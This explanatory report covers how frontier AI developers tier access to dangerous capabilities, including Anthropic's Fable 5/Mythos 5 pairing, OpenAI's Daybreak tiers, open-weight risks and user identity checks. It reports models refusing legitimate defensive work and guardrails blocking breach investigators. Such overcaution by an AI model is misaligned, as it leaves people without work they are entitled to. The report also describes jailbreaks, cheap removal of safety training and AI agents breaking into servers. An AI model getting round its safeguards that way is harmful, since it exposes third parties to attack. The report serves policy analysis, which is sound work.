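# Access policies for frontier AI models: who may use which capability, under what safeguards, and in which countries

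## What an access policy decides

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It can write, program, analyse documents and, when connected to other software, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many of its skills are dual-use. For example, a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also help intruders exploit them. Developers therefore rarely offer every capability to every user on the same terms. Their access policies set out who may use which capability, through which channel, under which safeguards and in which countries. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or closing the accounts of people who abuse it.

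To draw up such a policy a developer has to settle six questions:

- Which user: the general public, paying customers, vetted organisations, a handful of named partners, or the developer's own staff.
- Which capability: everything the model can do, or everything except certain fields such as offensive hacking or virology.
- Which mode of access: a chat product, an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers), a cloud reseller, an agent that operates other tools, or a copy of the model itself.
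- Which safeguards apply to that user, capability and mode.
- Which jurisdiction: the countries in which people may use the model and, in some cases, the nationalities of the people using it.
- Until when: the date or condition on which the terms widen, narrow or lapse.

The answers constrain one another. For example, a developer can lift a safeguard for a hospital's security team only if it knows the requests come from the hospital, which requires a mode of access where users identify themselves.

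### One model, released twice

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, while selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer. Anthropic set out the terms in its launch post.

| Question | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| User | General public | Security partners in Project Glasswing; selected biology researchers to follow |
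| Capability | All, except flagged requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on this model's outputs) | Cybersecurity opened for the security partners; biology and chemistry for the researchers |
| Mode | Subscription plans, Anthropic's API, third-party platforms | Through the partner programme |
| Safeguards | Classifiers with a weaker fallback model; 30-day retention of all traffic | Some classifiers lifted; 30-day retention of all traffic |
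| Jurisdiction | "Everywhere" | Partner by partner, in consultation with the US government |
| Until when | Free on subscription plans to 22 June, then against usage credits | Restricted until a broader trusted access programme opens |

A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it rates as risky. When one of Fable 5's classifiers blocks a request or output, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. This happened in under 5 per cent of sessions in Anthropic's early data, and the company acknowledged that some of the blocked requests are harmless.

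A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. It also concedes that developers probably cannot make any model fully immune to jailbreaks.

That concession is important because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public product, already contains the restricted capability, and only the safeguards prevent its use. A broad enough jailbreak would in effect turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5, though Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Sharing a model also lets the developer move a customer between tiers by changing settings, without training a second model. The claim that the two products share a model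 comes from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the claim on launch day, but customers cannot inspect the model to confirm it.

Product names are a poor guide to the terms of access. The launch post describes the biology programme in one passage as giving researchers Mythos 5, and in another as giving them Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. The second description is more useful because researchers can tell from it what they can and cannot ask.

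Two of the answers in the table changed quickly. The answer "everywhere" held for three days, until a US government order against use by foreign nationals led Anthropic to shut both models off for all customers. The retention rule lasted longer, but in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz reported in November 2026 that business customers would be able to keep the 30 days of records on their own cloud services, under their own encryption keys, instead of on Anthropic's.

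The pairing seems to have survived. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), a consumer guide and a weak source, describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one model, paired in the same way. Anthropic has widened access to the less guarded version by category of user. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), it opened Mythos 5.2 in December to verified cybersecurity teams in the US public sector, through a cloud region that Amazon runs for government work.

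### API access and released weights

All of these terms depend on the model running on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model without permission. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a trained model as both information and a tool. The model's file is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, while the running program is a tool that people can use remotely without having the file. API access gives customers the tool without the information. The customer sends a request, classifiers on the developer's servers check it, the model answers, and the developer keeps a record. At each step, the developer can refuse, slow down or log the request,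 or withdraw access.

Publishing the weights gives up all of those steps. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters that normally run alongside it. Removing the refusals built in by training takes slightly more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on fewer than 100 examples undid even techniques designed to resist tampering. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an older open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing.

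Once a developer publishes a model's weights, rules about users and countries fail because one lawful recipient can forward the file to anyone. The developer also cannot end access later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

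A developer can still attach a licence to published weights and sue people who break it, but it would first have to find them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists partial substitutes for monitoring, such as fingerprints that trace a modified model to its source and checks on publicly hosted derivatives. These can reveal some kinds of misuse but do not stop any. The size of a large model also keeps out people who lack powerful hardware and cannot afford it.

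The remaining option is to decide before release what the model will know. Casper and colleagues report that removing biology-related material from training data has durably reduced what some models know about biological risks, although one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. They leave open whether filtering can help where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, such as in hacking and cyber defence. Developers have most visibly restricted access to their models in that field in 2026.

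The same facts support the case for open weights. Toh and Jain oppose publishing frontier weights, but they list private deployment, adaptation to neglected languages, independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers among the benefits. If a developer cannot recall a model, no government can order the developer to switch it off, and events in June 2026 gave foreign customers reason to consider this.

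API access can also fail to contain a capability. Users jailbreak hosted models, intruders may steal weights, and rivals train their own models on the outputs. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year when the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update appeared. A developer can therefore enforce a policy on a hosted model, but the policy restricts a capability only for roughly as long as nobody else publishes an equivalent.

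### From GPT-2 to the gated cyber models

The works from 2019 to 2023 dealt with far weaker systems. They matter here as historical background because current policies still use their vocabulary.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concerns about misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. The company released a much smaller version, then larger ones, a procedure it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists releases of 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes could study the larger versions under special arrangements,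 an early form of access tier.

OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse and found little, though it could not see what well-resourced groups were doing. Meanwhile, independent students replicated GPT-2, and one group published a similar model before OpenAI had finished its release. By November, OpenAI accepted that withholding the last version would not stop a motivated imitator.

Shevlane later argued that GPT-2 had not been a case of structured access. OpenAI had varied only the size of the model it released, which weakened good and bad uses alike, and anyone who downloaded a version could modify it. His example of structured access was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API, with some uses permitted, some forbidden and others decided case by case. He argued that structured access needs two kinds of controls. Use controls cover "who, what, when, where, why,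 how", which is close to the six questions above. Controls on modification and reproduction keep users from rebuilding the model without those limits.

He also addressed the objection that this leaves developers with a great deal of power. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that handing out copies lets people use a technology without giving them any say over how others use it. The second point is sound, but it does little to help a customer whose access a developer or government has just removed.

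In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes six levels of release rather than a choice between open and closed: fully closed, staged, hosted, available by API, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes outside research easier but control harder, while keeping systems closed concentrates power in the companies that can afford to build them. She also notes that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, became more open than planned when its weights leaked 12 days after the company began hosting it in 2022.

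In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger model, whereas developers now restrict particular skills within a model and open them to users they have vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and software infrastructure providers, under Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a comparable scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, the London defence institute, describes this as the consolidation of an existing practice that still lacks shared, published criteria for who sets the tiers and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Toh and Jain propose giving regulators that job, but for now developers mostly write the rules themselves.

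### Who relies on the policy, and who can override it

Governments, business partners and the developer's own employees all make plans based on an access policy, and each stands to lose something different if the policy is vague.

Access policies affect a state's ability to defend its networks and to plan. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the security firms Dragos and Cisco kept their preview access after the June order, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. An agency that cannot predict whether it will keep access to a model cannot safely build its work around it. Hurel expects episodes like this to push governments towards domestic or open-weight models.

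An access policy can put partners' contracts and products at risk. A company that builds a service on a model needs to know which requests the model will answer, what records the developer keeps, and what happens if access stops. How soon access returns can also depend on whether the company gets the model directly from the developer or through another provider. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, it began with its own products and platform, and promised customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft only that their access would return as quickly as possible. Hurel adds that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access a developer has given them, which makes it hard for them to judge what their tests have covered.

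Access restrictions can stop employees from doing their jobs. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June order also covered the company's own foreign staff. A foreign engineer needs to know immediately whether she may open the model she maintains, and a colleague in sales needs to know what to tell a customer abroad. Without a written rule they will guess, and may break the law if they guess wrong.

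A government can override a developer's decisions by cutting access, as the US government did in June 2026 with an export control. Export controls are legal restrictions on sending goods, software or technology abroad or, in some cases, on sharing them with foreigners at home. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of such controls and warns companies that they may now have to determine their users' nationality.

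A government can also help choose the first users. Two weeks after the order, The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that the US government had cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and institutions. An executive order from the same month provides for a voluntary government preview of the most capable models before other trusted partners receive them.

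A government can also demand wider use than the developer allows. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over the company's limits on using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was designated a supply-chain risk.

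## Sorting capabilities and users into tiers

A developer starts an access policy by deciding which capabilities to restrict and which users to exempt from each restriction. These decisions sort users into access tiers, and everyone in a tier gets the same capabilities on the same conditions. Tiers spare the developer from negotiating with every customer, but they also group quite different users together. Developers have built their most detailed tier schemes for cybersecurity.

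### The differential-access method

Differential access, a method from June 2025, aims to give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers by offering defenders better terms of access. It addresses a weakness in common practice, where developers study what attackers could do with a capability but rarely study which defenders could safely use it. If a developer withholds the capability from everyone, attackers may still steal a model, build one or download an open-weight equivalent, and defenders fall behind, a gap termed "offensive overhang".

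The developer can choose from a range of approaches:

- **Promote access.** The developer offers the capability widely and may add early access or funding for defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it. This suits low-risk capabilities, and those that open-weight models already match.
- **Manage access.** Vetted users get more than the public does, under controls that differ by tier. This suits medium-risk capabilities and takes a lot of administration.
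- **Deny by default.** Only a few defenders get the capability, under close monitoring. This is for capabilities that would let a small criminal group attack like a state.

Even the strictest approach should leave some defenders better off. For example, a developer or government could keep a model to itself but use it to run simulated attacks on organisations that request them. Those organisations would learn their weaknesses without using the model themselves.

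To choose an approach, the developer first measures what the model can do. The method uses a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The scale runs from no skill (0) through apprentice (2), practitioner (3) and expert (4) to the skills of a well-resourced state (6). A model that scores 2 in one area of hacking and 5 in another counts as a 5. The score is a proxy for risk, which is harder to estimate because it also depends on how cheaply attackers can adopt the capability and how well defenders can respond. The developer also has to allow for what customers might add to the model. With supporting software built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, existing models completed complex attack sequences that they could not complete before.

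The next step is to set a goal, preferably a narrow one. A broad goal such as "fewer flaws in open-source software" leaves too many candidates for access. If the goal is to catch flaws while programmers are still writing the code, the candidates are the programmers and the platforms they work on. If the goal is to clean up existing code, the candidates are security researchers and organisations that examine code in bulk.

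The developer then rates each candidate for maturity and criticality. Maturity is how well an organisation protects itself and whether it has the staff to use the model. Criticality is how much other people and services depend on the organisation. All candidates for advanced capabilities should meet a baseline: moderate security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way to oversee how staff use the model, and a record of resolving incidents.

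Among those who qualify, priority goes to "keystone defenders", such as operating-system makers and large cloud providers, which score high on both measures. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many energy and water operators, have the same priority but need help to use the model safely. Independent security researchers come next. Few people depend on them directly, but they find flaws in widely used software.

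The developer waits until then to choose an approach and plan the organisational support and technical controls for it. In the method's sample scheme, keystone defenders can automate entire attack operations. Smaller security vendors and researchers can write proof-of-concept exploits (code that shows a flaw is real) but cannot plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards.

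The baseline would exclude many of the water and energy operators that the method ranks near the top, unless somebody pays to improve their security first. Because the method offers considerations rather than fixed rules, two developers whose models have identical test scores could reasonably choose different approaches.

### Sorting whole systems instead

Toh and Jain assign each AI system as a whole to one of three tiers. "AI for Learning" covers deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously or download. "AI for Exploration" covers more capable systems for research and business, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is available only to vetted organisations, through hosted access that the provider logs and can revoke.

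An evaluator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The system's tier is the highest of these ratings:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

For example, a moderately capable agent that acts for long periods with delegated authority would move towards Tier 3 because of its autonomy alone. A developer could not lower its tier by calling it an educational product.

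Toh and Jain's rule is simple, and a developer cannot offset a high risk on one axis with a low risk on another. But it is too coarse for a model with both harmless and dangerous skills. On a plain reading, Claude Fable 5 would fall into Tier 3 whatever its safeguards, and the public could not use it even to edit a letter. Differential access, which the schemes now in operation use, would let the public edit letters with the model while the developer restricts its use for writing exploits. Toh and Jain's proposal is stronger on who should decide. They want independent evaluation bodies to certify the tiers, although they accept that these bodies would have to coordinate across borders and that some developers would publish their weights anyway.

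### OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that an ordinary request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from an engineer or from someone who has stolen the code. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, while security teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work.

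On 14 April OpenAI added tiers to its trusted access programme and announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI limited this model at first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and warned that customers who want it to keep no record of their requests might face restrictions (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

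By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular web framework, and offered a safe alternative such as a version scanner. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. The trusted-access version declined to run the exploit against a live address, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, given the same request, wrote a program for attacking live targets and tested it by breaking into a local test service. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not more capable. It offered the model as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure.

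On 10 August the company reorganised access under Daybreak, its range of security products, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models with specialised training in finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

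OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives completion rates for advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue made little difference because it removed the filters around the model but not the refusals learned in training. A customer who needs exploit chains therefore gets almost nothing from Blue. The figures are OpenAI's own and cover its hardest category of request, so they do not show how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

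The terms have since become more complicated. In late November 2026 OpenAI listed them as follows.

| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
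| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red is open only to approved organisations, with a few exceptions, although in August OpenAI had described both tiers as available to individuals. Buying a contract does not guarantee access, and approval takes effect only once an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

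GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the narrowest access. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), OpenAI rates its hacking capability as "Critical", one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber, and offers it to selected Red customers first. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra under Blue refused them all. OpenAI has therefore made Blue less useful with each new generation of its main models, and defenders who stay in that tier must choose between the newest model and the more permissive one.

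### Anthropic: Project Glasswing and the life sciences

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. The first members of Project Glasswing, in April 2026, included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number at about 40 organisations and contrasted the project with OpenAI's attempt to reach as many defenders as possible. Anthropic later gave a figure of roughly 50.

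In early June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). They included power, water, telecommunications and healthcare organisations. Anthropic selected partners for which a successful attack on their code "could be catastrophic", according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

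Anthropic selects defenders by criticality, as the differential-access method uses the term, and uses security requirements to test their maturity. OpenAI customers, by contrast, can apply and try to qualify. Anthropic did not publish the names of the organisations it selected. Bug.hr's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*, citing the Financial Times, reported that they included NATO, ENISA, and organisations in Japan, India, South Korea and much of western Europe.

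Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes trusted access programmes for both cybersecurity and the life sciences, but the case for early access is stronger in cybersecurity. When a defender finds a software flaw, the maker can send a patch to millions of users, so a head start of a few months can protect people who never use the model. In biology, researchers may use the model to develop a vaccine or a treatment, but that takes years, so a few months' lead over an attacker helps much less. A developer therefore has less reason to hurry and can review each biology project individually, giving more weight to the laboratory's safety record than to the number of people who depend on it.

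### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model, Heron, that can hack at an expert level and answer virology questions well. Four types of user want access to four of its capabilities. The table gives one defensible decision for each pair of user type and capability.

| User | Reviewing and patching code | Writing an exploit for a published flaw | Probing live systems for ways in | Troubleshooting virus experiments |
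|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Open: most requests are harmless, and refusing them leaves flaws unfixed | Closed: Heron cannot tell an owner from an intruder | Closed: a mistake would harm a third party | Closed: general explanations of virology meet most people's needs |
| Security firm | Open: the firm needs no special terms for routine work | Open after vetting: the firm must prove that a patch works | Open for each contract: the client's written permission fixes the targets | Closed: skill in security is no evidence of skill in biosafety |
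| Water utility | Open, with training: its small team may not know how to begin | Closed until it has an isolated test system: an escaped exploit could reach the pumps | Only through a vetted firm: a failed test could interrupt the supply | Closed: the utility can send water samples to a specialist laboratory |
| Virology laboratory | Open: the laboratory writes software too | Closed: its IT supplier can test patches | Closed: it can hire a security firm when it needs a test | Open for named projects: the laboratory can show its biosafety approvals |

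Permission to use capabilities in one field does not extend to another. The security firm gets all the hacking capabilities but no virology, and the laboratory gets the reverse. A single scale of trust, on which a user at level 3 gets everything at level 3 and below, would give both users access to both fields for no benefit. Toh and Jain's rule would instead be too restrictive, because Heron's most dangerous capability would put the whole model in Tier 3 and deny the public the capabilities in the first column.

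That first column carries a risk because an intruder can paste in stolen code and claim to own it. The developer accepts the risk because far more people will use the capability to repair software than to attack it, and because other models already offer it. If Heron were much better at finding flaws than anything else on the market, the developer would need to reconsider the decision.

Some users don't fit any row. An independent researcher may have the skills of a security firm but no employer, contract or isolated test network. The developer could let her use the model to write exploits after an identity check (explained in the next section), but allow only organisations to do live testing. OpenAI has drawn roughly this line between Blue and Red, though it is stricter about exploits.

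### Gatekeepers, small defenders and open weights

Critics of these schemes object that a few AI companies now decide who can compete in the security market. A vendor without access has to compete with rivals that have a better model, and possibly with the developer itself. OpenAI has a conflict of interest, even if it never acts on it, because Daybreak includes its own tools for scanning code and preparing patches, and the company also decides which other security firms may build on its most capable cyber models.

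In April, OpenAI responded to the general objection by saying that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promising clear, objective criteria and more automated checks. Objective checks work well for identity, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which requires judgement. The objection remains valid until developers publish how they make such judgements and let applicants contest them. Giving the decision to a regulator would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but applicants would still need someone's permission.

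Small defenders have a related complaint, because both companies gave their most permissive models first to organisations with established security teams. Schools, clinics and small utilities are frequent targets and have few specialists. In August OpenAI partly addressed this with a partner programme that includes Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), these firms use the restricted models on their customers' behalf, and the customers never get direct access. A small utility can therefore benefit without hiring a specialist, if it can afford the partner's fees.

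Glasswing instead relies on the makers of widely used software to fix flaws in their products, which makes everyone who installs the updates safer. This is more efficient for common software, but it doesn't fix a utility's own badly configured network, and the utility still has to install the updates.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites TechCrunch's reporting that some independent researchers feel Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The article also quotes OpenAI as saying that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. That suggests the programme is broad, but a researcher cannot tell from it whether Blue will answer her request.

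The researchers' complaint also raises the most serious doubt about restricting access, which is how long a restriction can matter. In June, according to Bug.hr, Anthropic expected many companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months and warned that some might release them without protections against misuse. By June, OpenAI had also given a wider group of partners GPT-5.5, which Bug.hr described as similarly capable.

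Open-weight developers are close behind. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Both Anthropic and Moonshot have commercial reasons to make these claims, and rebuilding software is a different task from hacking it. The evidence supports a lead of months, but not a precise estimate of the lead in hacking skills.

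Restrictions can also hinder defenders during those months. When OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use advanced closed models to reverse-engineer the attack. CBS News reports that the models' guardrails wrongly flagged this work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the investigators switched to open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July letter that defenders need models comparable to their attackers' and urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

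The best reply is that a few months are valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the project's first weeks, but that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Any flaw still unpatched when an equivalent open model arrives is as dangerous as if nobody had found it.

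Developers can also help fix the flaws they report. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI sent candidate patches along with 304 critical findings in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that work on other fixes was still under way. But The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the owners had patched everything OpenAI reported. The difference matters because the number of repaired systems is a better measure of what a restriction has achieved than the number of flaws found.

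Restricting a capability is worthwhile when the model has a real lead, the selected defenders can act on what they find, and the fixes reach other people. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, the restriction mostly burdens defenders who follow the rules, and the developer should loosen it.

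## Checking who the user is

Once a developer has defined its tiers, it must determine each user's tier. Six attributes can matter, and people often confuse them: location, residence, nationality, employer, ownership of the employer, and purpose.

Suppose a Brazilian engineer who lives in Lisbon is in Beijing this week. She works for a Portuguese security firm majority-owned by a Shenzhen company, and she wants to test the network of a hospital that has hired the firm. A developer that blocks users in China would refuse her only until she left the country, while one that blocks Chinese-owned companies would refuse her wherever she was. A US order against foreign nationals would exclude her even if she moved to Boston. The hospital's consent would make no difference under any of these rules.

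| Attribute | Evidence | Cost of checking | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | IP address, which shows roughly where a connection comes from | Almost nothing, and software can repeat it at every login | A virtual private network disguises the connection; travellers lose access |
| Residence | Residence permit, proof of address | A few minutes for the user, plus a document review | People move, and new arrivals lack papers |
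| Nationality | Passport, citizenship or immigration papers | A document review, plus the duty to protect sensitive data | Many IDs do not show it; some people have two |
| Employer | Work email, company login, business registration | Some staff time at both companies | Former staff keep their accounts; contractors share them |
| Ownership of the employer | Company registers, shareholder declarations | Hours of research for a complicated group | Owners hide behind other companies; shares change hands |
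| Purpose | Description of the work, written permission from the target's owner | The most, because a person has to judge it | Applicants lie, or change their plans after approval |

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a typical check, in which the user photographs a physical government ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not scans or digital IDs. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. A forum thread, *Claude may require identity verification in some cases*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the process typically takes under five minutes. The check ties an account to a real person, which makes it harder for someone to return after a ban. It does not show who the user works for or what they intend to do.

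### Location and residence

The developers' ordinary country rules depend on where the user is. Anthropic offers Claude.ai only to customers "physically located" in a supported region. OpenAI supports its API only in the countries it lists. Under that rule, a Chinese citizen may use the API in Brussels even though China is not on the list.

A location rule works only if it covers every way of accessing a model. China has long blocked ChatGPT, but developers there could still use OpenAI's models through the API until the company cut off their access in July 2024, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

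Location checks also block people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers that they may be unable to log in while travelling, and that the error can persist after they return home. OpenAI also blocks customers who use payment methods from outside its supported countries. A bank card doesn't reliably show where its holder is, so this rule could exclude a student who has moved to a supported country but kept her old account.

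Residence is more stable than location but harder to prove. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an ID from a supported country to verify an organisation or account, but the company accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards as well as passports. This appears to let people from unsupported countries complete verification if they live in a supported one.

Where the model runs is a separate matter from where the user is. For example, OpenAI does not let customers choose to have GPT-6.1 Terra process their requests in the United Arab Emirates, but it notes that this restriction does not depend on the user's location.

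### Nationality

Neither company's identity check requires a passport, and a driving licence usually doesn't show the holder's citizenship. Even a passport may not be enough, because a foreign one doesn't show whether its holder is a US permanent resident, whom US export law treats much like a citizen. To apply a nationality rule, a developer would need immigration papers from many of its users. Greenberg Traurig noted that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to separate users by nationality.

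Anthropic's new privacy policy, in force since 8 July 2026, led to confusion about identity checks. ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new texts shows that the new one adds a category called "Verification Data". Anthropic may ask users to verify their age or identity and, depending on the method, collect an image of their ID, a photo or video of them, and facial geometry templates (measurements of the face). According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to Team, Enterprise or API customers.

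Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might want the checks to make Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available again. Some people also claimed that the company had used the new terms to reopen Fable 5 to verified US citizens during the suspension. The dates count against both ideas. Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, four days before the government's order, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July, a week before the policy took effect. The verification clause also covers only age and identity and doesn't mention citizenship. However, Anthropic's help page lists "safety and compliance measures" among the reasons for a check, so the company could use the same process to check nationality if it required documents that show it.

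### Employers and their owners

Developers rely heavily on logins through a company's own system, which show that the company currently recognises the user as one of its people. Since June 2026 OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to use stronger account security, but an organisation can instead attest that its own login system resists phishing. In effect the employer does the checking, and the developer has to trust the employer to remove access for people who leave.

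Before that, the developer has to establish that the organisation is real. OpenAI may ask for a company's legal name, address, registration number and official documents, and for proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the company. It may then check these against business-registration or tax records.

Checking who owns a customer takes more research. In September 2025 Anthropic barred organisations whose ownership puts them under control from places where it does not offer its products, such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. The ban, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), includes organisations "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Anthropic said that firms from these regions had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It argued that such firms can face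 legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use its models to improve their own.

Anthropic's announcement does not specify how to count indirect ownership toward the threshold. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 per cent of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in Ireland. The Shenzhen company can control both firms, but its share of the Irish one is only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6). The Irish firm is probably barred, because control is the general test and majority ownership is one example of it. A 50–50 joint venture is less clear, and a partner in one should ask Anthropic before building anything on its models.

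To find a business's owner, Anthropic can start with the registration details it collects, but company registers are often incomplete. The rule also costs the developer sales. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the rule could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions, and called it the first public move by a major US AI firm to block companies because of foreign ownership.

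### Purpose

Purpose matters most for dangerous capabilities, and it is the hardest attribute to prove. The request itself rarely reveals it, so a developer has to look at other evidence. OpenAI takes individual applicants for Daybreak Blue through several steps:

1. The applicant needs an eligible paid plan and turns on Advanced Account Security, which disables password logins.
2. She registers at least one physical security key, a small device that she can use to log in.
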